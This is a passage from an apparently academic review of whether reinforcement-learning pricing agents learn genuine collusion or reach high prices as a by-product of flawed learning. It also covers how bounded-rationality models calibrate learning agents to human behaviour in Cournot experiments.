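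This evidence shows that price cuts are followed by losses, but it is less clear why the agents learned to respond that way. The group reports that the severity of punishment varies "rather capriciously" with the distance from the usual prices, and that the average strategy across sessions is almost flat at fairly competitive prices. A firm that charged a low default price whenever it saw anything unfamiliar would also deter its rival, without having learned to punish. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, among others, dispute that the agents learned to punish. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues reply to other critics in *Algorithmic Collusion*, maintaining that agents that explore at random learn genuinely collusive strategies.

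### When theory predicts collusion

Possnig's *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion* (2023) gives conditions under which learning agents must move away from the one-shot equilibrium. Each firm is an actor-critic learner that chooses a quantity for each state it can observe. At every update, it moves that quantity a small step towards the one its critic estimates to be best, with some random noise. As the steps shrink, the firms' policies come to follow a differential equation in which each firm moves continuously towards its best reply to the other's current policy. The firms settle at an equilibrium with positive probability if it is stable under this equation, but never settle at an unstable one, for much the same reason that gradient learners avoid the saddle points Mazumdar and colleagues studied.

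The main application is a Cournot duopoly in which the price is either high or low, and the low price becomes more likely as total output rises. Both firms observe the same state, A or B. Producing the Nash quantity in both states is always an equilibrium, but it is unstable whenever

|b + D| > 1

Here b is the slope of a firm's one-shot best reply, which lies between −1 and 0 in these markets. D measures how much extra output changes the chances of leaving each state, weighted by the effect on future profit.

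If the state is the last price, D is zero because an extra unit of output makes a low price more likely by the same amount in both states. It therefore raises the chance of leaving the high-price state as much as it lowers the chance of leaving the low-price state. The condition for instability is then not met, and the agents can learn the Nash quantity.

Possnig then constructs a richer state, which switches after every low price and stays the same after every high one. It records whether the number of low prices so far is odd or even. Extra output now makes the firms more likely to leave whichever state they are in, so the two effects add up instead of cancelling, and D can be large.

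The same state can support collusion. Suppose the firms produce little in state A and a lot in state B. A firm in state A is tempted to produce more, but that makes a low price more likely, which would move both firms to state B. A firm in state B is tempted to produce less, but that makes a high price more likely, which would keep both firms in state B. Either deviation would therefore reduce the firm's expected future profit.

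In a numerical example with a discount factor of 0.98, b is −0.5 and D is 2.28, so their sum is 1.78 and the Nash equilibrium is unstable. The Nash quantity is 1.58. In the collusive equilibrium, each firm produces 1.52 in one state and 1.94 in the other. Possnig started 96 simulations close to the Nash quantity. When the firms observed only the last price, every run stayed nearby. With the richer state, every run moved away, and most ended near one of two mirror-image collusive equilibria.

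The result rests on several conditions:

- The critic's estimates must become accurate, apart from a small and smooth error, and the learning steps must shrink at a suitable rate.
- Both firms must observe the same state.
- The proof that a collusive equilibrium exists uses an S-shaped relation between total output and the chance of a low price. Whether that equilibrium attracts learners depends on a separate stability condition.
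- Convergence to collusion has positive probability, but the theory doesn't say how large that probability is.

The simulations also gave the firms exact best replies, so they illustrate the differential equation but don't test whether agents could learn the same thing from their own profits. The collusion in the example is mild, since the firms' average output falls below the Nash quantity only if they spend more than about six-sevenths of the rounds in the low-output state. Possnig's 2024 version of *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion* adds that some states allow agents to learn the best symmetric equilibrium of a closely related game with a finite set of quantities.

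In this theory, the designer chooses the state. The agents learn how much to produce in states A and B, but the rule that moves them between the two is fixed beforehand. This makes "discover" too strong for the result, and it suggests that a regulator might look at what information pricing software keeps. The theorem also doesn't settle the case of the Q-learning agents above, which remember one round but see each firm's exact price.

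### Evidence from soft actor-critic agents

The main policy-gradient evidence comes from Frick, who trained 100 pairs of SAC agents in the same Bertrand market. The agents saw only the last prices and their own profits. Possnig's proofs don't cover these agents, which use large neural networks and no discount factor.

Profits first fell towards the Nash level and then rose. After about 50,000 rounds, the profit index ranged from 0.1 to 0.6 across pairs, with a mean of about 0.3. Frick then switched off learning and randomness, let each pair settle, and forced one agent to make its most profitable one-round price cut. In 36% of these tests, the agent that cut its price earned no more over the next 100 rounds than it would have without the cut.

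In the pairs that passed, the rival lowered its price for one round, and then both firms gradually raised their prices back. The agents remembered only one round, so they couldn't track how long a punishment had lasted. They recovered by repeatedly matching each other's low price and then each moving slightly above it. In the pair that Frick maps in detail, prices recovered this way after small cuts, but large cuts sent both firms to a second resting point near the Nash price. Of the unprofitable cuts, 83% remained unprofitable when the agent repeated them for five rounds.

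Another figure in the paper weakens the argument. Frick gives a profit index of about 0.4 for "uniform pricing", which seems to mean prices drawn evenly at random. (If both firms draw from the whole range Frick allows, the demand formula gives about 0.52.) The average trained pair therefore earned less than two firms that ignore each other. An index of 0.3 is supracompetitive, but it can't be evidence of coordination by itself.

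Second, 41% of the tested cuts were already unprofitable after 10,000 rounds, when prices were still close to Nash. The share fell to 29% at 30,000 rounds and ended at 36%, and the 95% confidence intervals for the first and last figures overlap. A firm at the Nash price is playing its one-round best reply, so a price cut is unprofitable whether or not its rival would retaliate. The final 36% therefore includes both pairs in which retaliation deters undercutting and pairs in which undercutting would gain little anyway.

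Frick reports that profitable deviations typically gain hundredths of a percent, with the gain spread over 100 rounds. If both firms charge the price that gives an index of 0.3, a completely unpunished cut raises one round's profit by about 0.9%, or 0.009% on this measure. The reported gains are therefore small mainly because undercutting gains little at these prices, and they don't show that the agents were almost perfectly deterred.

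The price paths are better evidence than the pass rate. A firm that undercuts a rival priced well above the Nash price always gains in that round, so it can lose overall only if the cut lowers its later profits. Some pairs clearly learned responses that have this effect, although Frick's average path includes only pairs that passed the test. It is less certain how common these responses are. The correlation between passing and profit was only 0.20, and the pass rate among pairs with high prices would be more informative. A brief trial of PPO produced higher profits without any punishment.

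### Petrol stations and the time scale

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations. In a 2024 study, Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu compared margins before and after stations adopted pricing algorithms. According to Frick's summary, margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors also adopted algorithms, but did not change significantly when a station adopted alone. Possnig cites a figure of 28% from the 2020 working paper.

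Margins rose only when competing stations both adopted the software, which suggests that competition itself weakened. If the software had only improved demand forecasts, a station that adopted alone should have benefited as well. But margins don't show how the programs would respond to a price cut, so the study can't distinguish programs that punish price cuts from programs that have merely stopped undercutting. Companies also rarely disclose how their pricing software works, and it may not learn by trial and error.

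Margins rose gradually over a couple of years. Frick notes that this is consistent with the algorithms learning, but also that Byrne and de Roos found a similar time scale for human collusion in petrol retailing. The slow rise could therefore reflect managers learning to use the software.

German petrol prices change about once an hour on average, and at that pace Q-learning's million rounds would take 114 years. Rounds could be shorter, but each must last long enough for customers to respond and for the firm to observe its profit. Frick's 50,000 rounds, about a twentieth as many, would take nearly six years at the hourly pace, which is still roughly three times as long as German margins took to rise.

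The gap may be smaller than the convergence times suggest. Calvano and colleagues point out that their agents start to raise prices long before their strategies stop changing. A firm could also train its software in a simulation before using it, though the software would then face rivals it had never trained with. Neither point shows that the German stations' software learned to collude the way the simulated agents did.

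### Removing the threat

If threats of punishment keep prices high, prices should fall when agents stop making them. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) proposes a method called CURB that comes close to testing this. CURB is based on the assumption that these threats keep prices high, and it changes the agents' training in two ways.

The first change is a penalty for retaliation. CURB uses the last 500 rounds to compare the prices a firm charged after its rival priced below the recent median with the prices it charged after other rounds. The difference between the two distributions is a number from 0 to 1. For example, if a firm always charges either a low price or a high price, and chooses the low one 80% of the time after its rival prices below the median and 10% of the time otherwise, the difference is 0.7. CURB multiplies this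 number by a penalty strength and subtracts the result from the firm's profit, on a scale where the joint-profit benchmark earns each firm 1. At a strength of 0.2, the firm in the example loses 0.14 per round.

The second change adds five made-up records to each agent's experience every 100 rounds. In each record, the agent undercuts its rival, earns the full one-round profit and faces no retaliation.

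Together, the two changes lowered the average profit index of Q-learning agents in the Bertrand duopoly from 0.88 to 0.003 at a penalty strength of 0.2. They also lowered the index to zero in a Cournot market at a strength of 0.5, and substantially reduced it for agents that use a neural network instead of a table.

Invented experience alone left profits close to their original level. This favours the collusion view, because agents that priced high out of ignorance should have cut their prices when shown that undercutting was profitable. The penalty alone, at the same strength of 0.2, only partly lowered profits. Either some threats survived the penalty, or some of the high prices never depended on threats. In a forced-deviation test of agents trained with the penalty alone, the rival no longer responded to a price cut. However, that test used a penalty strength of 0.5, so it can't show whether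 any threats remained at 0.2.

Sivachandran and Paleja prove that a strong enough penalty rules out any equilibrium that relies on punishment. The proof covers two firms. For the payoffs in the Bertrand duopoly, it requires a penalty strength of at least about 1, which is twice the highest value in the experiments. The proof also doesn't guarantee that prices fall to the Nash level once the threats of punishment are gone, which is why CURB includes the invented experience.

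The penalty may instead work by pushing firms to try prices they had neglected. Because CURB calculates it from 500 past rounds, the deduction is almost the same whichever price the firm charges now, so it gives the firm little direct reason to stop retaliating. But it lowers the table entries the firm has been using and leaves the others unchanged, which could lead the firm to switch prices. A deduction of the same size but unrelated to retaliation would separate the two explanations. If profits fell just as much under it, CURB's success would be weak evidence that threats had kept prices high.

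## The view that high prices are a by-product of learning

Prices can stay high without any threat of retaliation if the agents underestimate what a price cut would earn. Calvano and colleagues call this spurious collusion. The clearest evidence comes from agents that have no memory or put no weight on future profits, because threats can't explain their high prices.

### Price cuts that the agents never test

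*The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2023) simulates two firms that sell identical goods. Buyers want one unit in total at any price up to 10, the cheaper firm makes the whole sale, and a unit costs 2. The firms choose from 100 prices, and on this grid the Nash price is 2.03 or 2.13. Each firm keeps one profit estimate per price and always charges the price with the highest estimate. After each round, it moves only the estimate for the price it charged, 10% of the way towards the profit just earned. The estimates start between 10 and 20, which is more than any firm can earn in this market, so at first each price earns less than its estimate, the estimate falls, and the firm moves on to another price.

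When a firm's rival charges less, the firm earns nothing and lowers its estimate for the price it charged by 10%. An estimate of 15 falls below 3 after 16 such rounds. Suppose most estimates have fallen that far when both firms happen to charge 8, split the sale and earn 3 each. If neither firm has an estimate above 3 for any other price, both will charge 8 forever. Either firm could win the whole sale and earn 5.9 by charging 7.9, but its estimate for 7.9 is low because its rival charged even less in the rounds when it tried that price. The firm would have to charge 7.9 again to correct the estimate.

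In 100 simulations, the median final price was 8.34 and the lowest was 5.06. Asker and colleagues prove that such firms can end up at any price on the grid, depending on the starting estimates.

The result changes if the firms use counterfactual updates, in which a firm observes its rival's price, works out what every other price would have earned in that round, and updates all its estimates at once. When the rival charges 8, the estimate for 7.9 rises towards 5.9 and the firm undercuts. All 100 simulations settled at 2.13 after about 105 rounds. Final prices were also lower, ranging from 2.03 to 3.84, when the firms knew only that a lower price never reduces sales.

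Asker and colleagues also tested firms that remembered the last prices but didn't use counterfactual updates. When these firms put no weight on future profits, their median price was 8.75. With a discount factor of 0.95, it was 10, the monopoly price. Most of the increase above the Nash price therefore didn't depend on threats. Patient firms with memory still reached a median price of 6.25 when they used counterfactual updates, but this result is harder to interpret. The updates give the correct profit for the current round, but the firm still has to estimate what would follow a price it never charges, so either threats or estimation errors could keep prices up.

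Calvano and colleagues attribute the high prices to the agents' high starting estimates. In a similar market with a unit cost of 1 and a monopoly price of 2, they gave memoryless agents neutral starting estimates and let them explore at random. Prices almost always fell to about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. Asker and colleagues had tried adding random exploration while keeping the high starting estimates, and the median price fell from 8.03 with very little exploration to 4.15 with a lot. Untested price cuts clearly explain the high prices in Asker and colleagues' market, but they explain the original Q-learning experiment less convincingly, because agents there had neutral starting estimates and explored at random for hundreds of thousands of rounds.

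### Errors that keep two agents in step

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, use an investment game to show that random exploration doesn't always solve the problem. Two players have $2 each and choose whether to keep the money or invest it in a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor of 1.8, and the players split it equally. If both invest, each ends up with $3.60, and if both keep their money, each has $2. If only one invests, the investor gets $1.80 and the other ends up with $3.80. Keeping the money earns a player $0.20 more than investing, whatever the other player does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which investing corresponds to setting a high price.

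The table shows two memoryless Q-learning agents with a learning rate of 0.05. For simplicity, they ignore the future and don't explore during these rounds. Earlier experiments have just raised A's estimate for keeping above its estimate for investing.

| Round | Choices | Payoffs of A and B | A's new estimates (invest, keep) | B's new estimates (invest, keep) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 3.60, 3.61 | 3.60, 3.55 |
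| 1 | A keeps, B invests | 3.80 and 1.80 | 3.60, 3.62 | 3.51, 3.55 |
| 2 | Both keep | 2 and 2 | 3.60, 3.54 | 3.51, 3.47 |
| 3 | Both invest | 3.60 and 3.60 | 3.60, 3.54 | 3.51, 3.47 |

B loses money in round 1 and stops investing. Both agents then earn only 2, so their estimates for keeping fall. Neither agent is investing, so their estimates for investing don't change and still mostly reflect the time when both invested. Both therefore go back to investing. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. The agents explore independently, but their estimates move together because each payoff depends on both choices.

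If the pool grows by a factor g, cooperation can persist as long as the share of rounds with random choices is below

1 − √((2 − g)/g)

For g = 1.8 the threshold is two thirds, but most experiments use 10% or less. At 10%, Banchio and Mantegazza's formulas imply that coupled agents prefer to invest about 99% of the time. The derivation treats learning as continuous and assumes that both agents start with the same estimates. Simulated pairs with different starting estimates behave chaotically, but their averages are similar.

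The underlying cause is that an agent updates its estimate for a frequent action much faster than its estimate for a rare one. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that if all estimates change at the same speed and every action keeps occurring, an agent learns its dominant action whatever the others do. Counterfactual updates equalise the speeds, which explains why they worked for Asker and colleagues. Coupling also occurs outside pricing. In a simulated auction for search advertising, bidding on everything was the dominant strategy, but in 18 of 50 runs two advertisers stopped bidding on each other's brand names, which doubled their profits.

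However, coupling can occur without memory, and memoryless agents in the original Q-learning experiment ended up close to the Nash level. Coupling therefore can't explain why the agents with memory earned so much more, unless memory makes coupling much stronger.

### Exploration that ends too soon

Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, simulate battery operators that buy and sell stored electricity and see only past market prices and their own payoffs. The operators quickly reach outcomes that look collusive, which Abada and Lambin attribute to poor exploration. Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024), in *Collusion by mistake*, explain how this happens with memoryless Q-learning agents in a prisoner's dilemma. When both agents estimate a higher value for cooperation than for defection, trying defection again can correct their estimates, but if exploration fades too quickly, they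 stop trying it before the estimates are corrected. If exploration continues at a constant rate forever, the agents don't settle on cooperation, although they may still cycle in and out of it as Banchio and Mantegazza's agents do.

The original Q-learning experiment was long, but its exploration also ran out. After a million rounds, an agent with 3,375 table entries would make only about 4,600 more random picks on average, mostly in the few states that the two agents still visited.

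Abada and colleagues tested the idea in a Cournot market with agents that remember one round. They varied the exploration rate at the end of training from 0.1% to 10%, and more exploration led to less cooperation. Calvano and colleagues similarly suggest that the memoryless Cournot agents in Waltman and Kaymak's 2008 study produced low output because their exploration faded so quickly that it undermined learning.

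Firms have a reason to replace software that earns less than it could. In *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025) treat the design of the software as a game between two owners, each of whom sets a learning rate, an exploration rate and a discount factor. They simulated all one million combinations of 1,000 settings per owner. In the only equilibrium, prices were slightly above the competitive level. Very high prices required combinations that the owners would have to choose jointly. The simulated agents earn real profits while they explore, so the result may not hold for firms that first train their software in a simulation.

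### An audit of 1,024 trained pairs

Agents with memory could in principle punish each other, so we can't tell from the mechanisms above whether they do. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso review three earlier studies that give reasons to doubt that they do. Den Boer and colleagues showed that strategies that are neither equilibria nor punishment schemes can produce the familiar pattern of a price cut, a response and a recovery. Epivent and Lambin found that price wars follow price increases as well as cuts. Eschenbaum and colleagues paired agents from different training runs with learning switched off, and prices fell to the Nash level on average.

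Lopes de Moraes and De Losso combined these approaches. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning agents for two million rounds each in the market that Calvano's group had used, then switched off learning and exploration. The average price index was 0.67. If both firms charge the price that corresponds to this index, the demand formula gives a profit index of about 0.87, close to the profit index of 0.85 that Calvano's group reported.

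After a forced undercut, the rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, and both prices later returned to their previous pattern in 1,006. But forcing a firm to raise its price to the joint-profit level, which a cartel has no reason to deter, had much the same effect. In 960 pairs the rival cut its price, typically from 1.78 to about 1.51, and prices then recovered.

Prices recover so reliably because of the structure of the learned tables. With learning off, the last two prices determine the next two, and the market has only 225 possible states, so it must eventually repeat itself. In 914 pairs, every starting state leads to the same final prices or the same cycle (an attractor), so these pairs would return to their usual prices after any disturbance. Even pairs of randomly filled tables returned to their earlier prices in 70% of tests, compared with 99% for trained pairs, though the random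 pairs took about 14 rounds instead of five.

The high prices also depended on agents playing the partners they had trained with. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired agents from different training runs, the index fell from 0.669 to 0.134. It fell just as far when the agents' original pairs had settled on the same price. Calvano's group had found a similar drop with learning switched on. The profit index of rematched agents fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then partly recovered.

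The most important test is whether an agent could profit by deviating. Undercutting for one round and then returning to the old strategy did not raise profit in 946 pairs, or 92%. On average, it gained 0.035 in the first round and lost 0.208 afterwards. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then computed the best possible strategy against each agent's partner, allowing for the partner's reactions in every state. Switching to it would have raised an agent's discounted profit by 17.5% on average, and both agents were already playing best replies in only one pair. The learned responses therefore deter a simple undercut but not a well-planned deviation, which the agents never try.

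This may explain why the invented experience that Sivachandran and Paleja gave their agents barely lowered profits by itself. If undercutting for one round is unprofitable against most trained partners, the agents' own experience would have contradicted the invented experience.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also increased the number of available prices from 15 to 200 without training the agents for longer, and the index fell from 0.64 to 0.23. Limited exploration therefore doesn't always raise prices. Agents that stop exploring too early may miss a profitable deviation, but agents also need enough experience to coordinate on high prices.

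### What remains of the collusion view

Some of these tests are less damaging to the collusion view than they seem. Strategies with a single attractor can still involve real punishment. One example is "win-stay, lose-shift", a rule that repeats the last choice after a good payoff and changes it after a bad one. If both players in the investment game use this rule and one deviates, both keep their money for one round and then return to investing. Every starting state leads back to joint investment, yet the rule is an equilibrium for any discount factor of at least 1/8, because a deviation gains 0.20 once and loses 1.60 in the next round. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) reports that the most successful Q-learning agents in a simplified market learned a strategy of this kind.

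The response to price increases isn't decisive either. Calvano and colleagues point out that grim trigger also punishes increases, though they find it puzzling that agents would learn this by trial and error. In another of the audit's tests, 77% of agents undercut an opponent that played grim trigger, even though this ended its cooperation for good. But these agents had never met such an opponent and could no longer learn, so the test mainly confirms that their strategies don't transfer to new partners.

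The 17.5% gain is harder to dismiss, but about half of the original sessions reached an equilibrium on the path of play, and the average loss was only 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept these figures but think they cover only one-step deviations. If Calvano's group compared each strategy with the full best reply, as its description suggests, the two results conflict. Differences in training explain part of the gap, since the average gain fell to 10.4% when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso retrained five pairs under the original stopping rule. Five pairs are too few to resolve the disagreement, but it could be resolved by running both calculations on the same finished tables.

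The by-product view also has to explain why patience matters. When Calvano and colleagues gave randomly exploring agents a one-round memory in the market with identical goods, prices were competitive when the discount factor was low, but profits exceeded 80% of the monopoly level when it was high. The collusion view predicts this. An account based only on missed opportunities doesn't explain why patient agents would miss more of them.

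Both sides agree that prices are supracompetitive, and buyers pay them whatever the cause, but the cause matters more for choosing a remedy. If high prices depend on a particular pairing of agents, a regulator could disrupt them by making firms retrain or replace their software. However, Calvano's group found that rematched agents began to coordinate again within tens of thousands of rounds.

### Which mechanisms apply to policy gradients

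Untested price cuts are mainly a problem for Q-tables, which store a separate estimate for each price. A firm with a Gaussian policy centred on a price of 8 keeps drawing prices slightly below 8, and if these earn more, its average price falls. This works only while the policy remains somewhat random. Policies that assign a separate probability to each price are more vulnerable, because they rarely sample a price once its probability has fallen.

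Coupling requires an agent to keep old estimates after its rival has changed its behaviour. REINFORCE and PPO mostly avoid this by collecting fresh data for each round of updates. In the investment game, keeping the money earns 0.20 more whatever the rival does, so the expected policy-gradient update of a memoryless agent always makes keeping more likely. SAC is more prone to outdated estimates because it learns from stored experience, which can be out of date. Calvano and colleagues argue that agents with continuous actions can't get stuck on a boundary between two actions, as Banchio and Mantegazza's agents do. That rules out this particular cycle, but SAC's stored data can still be out of date.

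Exploration can end too soon under any learning rule. In the investment game, the expected change in a simple policy is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of keeping the money. Learning is therefore about 25 times slower when p is 1% than when it is 50%, and training may stop before a nearly deterministic policy has changed. SAC counteracts this by rewarding randomness.

In Abada and colleagues' Cournot simulations, apparent collusion disappeared when agents used Exp3 (a memoryless rule that gives extra weight to payoffs from rarely chosen actions), REINFORCE or an actor-critic method. This supports the idea that the problem lies in Q-learning, but the evidence comes from one type of market, and Frick's SAC agents reached supracompetitive prices in a Bertrand market.

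Policy-gradient agents with memory could also miss profitable deviations that take several rounds, because noise drawn independently each round rarely produces the right sequence of prices. But the argument that prices must eventually repeat applies only when the number of states is finite. Neural-network agents with continuous prices may have several resting points, like the SAC pair that Frick mapped.

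## The view that people are neither equilibrium players nor unlimited learners

The dispute about collusion concerns software playing against software, but economists also use learning agents to simulate markets in which people make the decisions. These simulations are useful only if the agents behave as people do. In *Learning and Calibrating Heterogeneous Bounded Rational Market Behaviour with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Evans and Ganesh (2024) argue that neither Nash play nor standard reinforcement learning matches human behaviour. Both assume that every firm maximises its profit, whereas people's ability to reason is limited and varies from person to person.

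Evans and Ganesh's work belongs to agent-based modelling, which simulates an economy from the decisions of many individual agents. Modellers usually write the decision rules by hand, so the results depend on their judgement. Agents that learn from their own profits need no hand-written rules, but they may become better at the game than the people they represent. Evans and Ganesh use learning agents but limit the agents' skill.

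### What students did in a Cournot experiment

The Cournot data come from experiments that Fouraker and Siegel published in 1963. The experiments used the same market as the example throughout, and participants could choose any whole-number quantity from 8 to 32. The duopolies had 64 students and the triopolies had 66. The Nash quantities, 20 in the duopolies and 15 in the triopolies, were the most common choices but made up at most 20% of decisions. Choices also peaked at 15 and 25 in the duopolies and at 20 in the triopolies.

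Average output says little about how well people played the duopoly. The permitted range is centred on 20, so students who chose at random would also have averaged 20. Mistakes were cheap, too. Against a rival that produces 20, a firm producing q earns

16 − 0.04 × (q − 20)²

and Gates and Westcott (1981), in *Extended optima and equilibria for continuous games*, report that these profits were in cents. Choosing 15 or 25 instead of 20 therefore cost a student one cent. The students worked from profit tables with rounded entries. If the rounding was to the nearest cent, every quantity from 17 to 23 would have seemed equally good.

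### A penalty for leaving the prior

In Evans and Ganesh's model, an agent starts with a prior, a probability for each action before it has thought about the game. Thinking lets the agent move away from the prior, but at a cost. The agent maximises

expected profit − λ × KL

where λ is the strength of the penalty and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy π has moved from the prior. It is the sum, over all actions a, of π(a) × log(π(a)/prior(a)). It equals zero when the policy matches the prior and grows as the policy concentrates on actions that the prior considered unlikely.

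Suppose the rival produces 20, λ is 1, and the prior gives each of the 25 quantities the same probability.

| Policy | Average profit | KL | Profit minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose at random | 13.92 | 0 | 13.92 |
| Always produce 20 | 16.00 | 3.22 | 12.78 |
| Best compromise | 15.50 | 0.54 | 14.96 |

For this agent, working out the exact best reply isn't worth the effort, and it would even do better by choosing at random. To find the best compromise, consider moving a little probability from one action to another. At the optimum this can't help, so profit(a) − λ × log(π(a)/prior(a)) must be the same for every action. Solving for π gives

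π(a) ∝ prior(a) × exp(profit(a)/λ)

With a uniform prior, the first factor drops out, leaving the logit rule, which economists have long used to model individual choice. In the duopoly, the agent's choices then follow roughly a bell curve around 20 with a variance of 12.5 × λ. At λ = 1, the standard deviation is about 3.5, and the agent chooses 20 about 11% of the time and 15 and 25 about 4% of the time each. The agent's choices approach its best reply as λ approaches zero and its prior as λ grows.

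SAC's entropy bonus, which rewards randomness, produces the same bell curve because a KL penalty with a uniform prior differs from it only by a constant. SAC uses the randomness to improve training, but here it represents the limits of human reasoning.

### Quantal response equilibrium

The calculation so far took the rival's behaviour as given. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, extended the idea to all players. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player chooses better actions more often than worse ones, and evaluates them against the others' actual, noisy play. They prove that such an equilibrium exists and that the logit version approaches a Nash equilibrium as the noise disappears. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, write the logit rule with a precision parameter, which is 1/λ in the notation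 here. They stress that players make errors less often when the errors would lose them more payoff, and that one player's errors can change everyone else's choices.

In the duopoly, the errors leave the equilibrium average at 20, as with the noisy policy-gradient learners. Two firms that each draw their choices from a bell curve centered on 20 are therefore already in a quantal response equilibrium.

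The triopoly is different, because the permitted range leaves more room for error above the Nash quantity of 15 than below it. Errors therefore raise average output, and the firms respond by aiming lower, but not by enough to cancel the effect. At λ = 5, the logit formula gives an equilibrium in which each firm's bell curve peaks at 13.6 but its output averages 16.4. The average price is about 0.43, compared with 0.60 in the Nash equilibrium, so errors alone can make a market look more competitive than theory predicts.

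### Players with different levels of skill

Evans and Ganesh give each agent its own λ, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ (negative draws count as zero). This variation in skill can give the predicted choices both a sharp peak and long tails. If half the duopolists have a λ of 0.25 and half have 1.75, the average is still 1, but the share choosing exactly 20 rises from 11% to 16%, and the share at least 10 units away rises from 0.7% to 1.7%.

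The model has only two fitted parameters, μ and σ, however many agents there are. Evans and Ganesh tried 42 combinations and kept the one with the lowest error. They trained a single PPO policy that takes the agent's λ as an input, instead of a separate policy for every agent.

Training perfect maximisers and adding noise afterwards would have produced agents that had never learned to respond to other players' mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an agent that has met only equilibrium players has no reason to learn to play rock against someone who always picks scissors.

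When its agents differ in skill, the model comes close to an equilibrium concept that Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer developed in *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*. In one version of their theory, players know how skill varies across the population, and in another they systematically underestimate how skilled the others are. Evans and Ganesh say only that their agents approximate such an equilibrium, because PPO is not generally guaranteed to reach it.

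One step in the training doesn't match the derivation. PPO needs a penalty for each sampled action, and the natural choice would be log(π(a)/prior(a)), because its average over the policy's own choices is the KL. The formula in the paper also multiplies this logarithm by π(a), although sampling already weights each action by that probability. For the bell curve in the table above, this would reduce the average penalty from 0.54 to 0.06. If the software follows the printed formula, its agents are not exactly logit players, and a fitted μ of 1 implies much less noise than the equations suggest.

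### The error table

Evans and Ganesh compared laboratory data with the predictions of the equilibrium, agents trained with standard PPO, and their fitted model. Besides the Cournot markets, they used an order-rationing experiment with two retailers and a price-forecasting experiment in a cobweb market. They split each data set in half five times, fitted μ and σ on one half, measured the error on the other, and then swapped the halves. The table shows root mean squared errors.

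| Experiment | Equilibrium | Standard PPO | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order rationing | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Cournot duopoly | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Cournot triopoly | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Cobweb market | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The fitted model had the lowest error everywhere, and the differences were large compared with the variation across splits (standard deviation at most 0.005). The equilibrium and standard PPO had similar errors because PPO learned to play close to the equilibrium. This supports the view that independent learners end up at the equilibrium, at least with PPO in these games, but neither PPO nor the equilibrium models the students well.

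### An uneven contest

The comparison favours the fitted model, because neither rival had any parameters to fit. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) point out in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that a model which includes Nash play as a special case must fit at least as well as Nash play once its extra parameter is free to vary. Testing on held-out data guards against overfitting. But the held-out choices came from the same experiments, and a rival that always predicts a single quantity will do badly on any widely spread data.

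In the Cournot markets, a model in which students choose at random would have a lower error than both rival predictions. The errors in the table seem to average over the 25 permitted quantities, since predicting 20 every time, when a fifth of students choose it, gives an error of about 0.16 on that measure. If the remaining choices were spread evenly, the random model's error would be 0.033, and it can't exceed 0.08 as long as no quantity attracts more than a fifth of the choices. The fitted model's errors are 0.04 and 0.03. Its plotted predictions reproduce the peak at the Nash quantity, which random choice can't, but the table doesn't show how much this lowers the error, and much of the improvement may come from predicting a spread of quantities.

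Two earlier models would have been a harder test for Evans and Ganesh than Nash play. In *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Capacity Allocation Games with the Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2012), Chen, Su and Zhao fitted a quantal response equilibrium to the same order-rationing data and found that it explained them better than several other behavioural theories. In *A Bayesian Level-k Model in n-Person Games* (2021), Ho, Park and Su studied Cournot markets using a model in which players reason a limited number of steps about one another. They found that players adapted to past play, but found no significant change in how many steps players reasoned.

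The case for differences in skill is somewhat stronger. The best-fitting σ was nonzero in every experiment, although the error table doesn't include the best model in which everyone has the same λ. *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (2019) provides independent evidence from matching-pennies games. It rejected quantal response behaviour in the pooled data but could not reject it for more than half of the subjects when they were tested individually. We would expect this if people follow the same kind of rule with different amounts of noise, but individual tests also reject less often because they have less data.

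Another problem is that λ is measured in units of profit. If the experimenters had paid 100 times as much and λ had stayed at 1, the standard deviation would have fallen from 3.5 to 0.35 and nearly everyone would have chosen 20. Real people probably wouldn't become that precise. Goeree and colleagues describe experiments with the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to claim the larger share of a growing pot or pass. Theory predicts that the first player will claim it immediately, but most didn't, even with thousands of dollars at stake. A λ estimated from penny stakes is therefore unreliable for predicting how managers behave when they risk large sums.

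### Why the choices peak at 15 and 25

A uniform prior can't explain the extra peaks in the duopoly. Against a rival that averages 20, producing 16 earns more than producing 15, so an agent with any positive λ chooses 16 more often than 15. Mixing agents with different λs doesn't change this.

Evans and Ganesh attribute the peaks to a preference for round numbers. They gave extra prior weight to 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30, and the model then captured all the peaks. Because they made this change after seeing the data, they left it out of the error table.

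That was the right decision, because a freely chosen prior can fit any observed choice frequencies in which every quantity occurs. Setting the prior proportional to the frequency times exp(−profit/λ) makes the model reproduce the data exactly. Haile and colleagues prove that quantal response equilibrium can likewise match any such pattern of behaviour in a single game, unless the researcher restricts the random errors in advance. Goeree and colleagues reply that researchers do restrict them in practice, by assuming independent errors with the same distribution for every action, and often require one model to fit several versions of a game. This defence holds for Evans and Ganesh's uniform prior, but not for a prior chosen to match the peaks.

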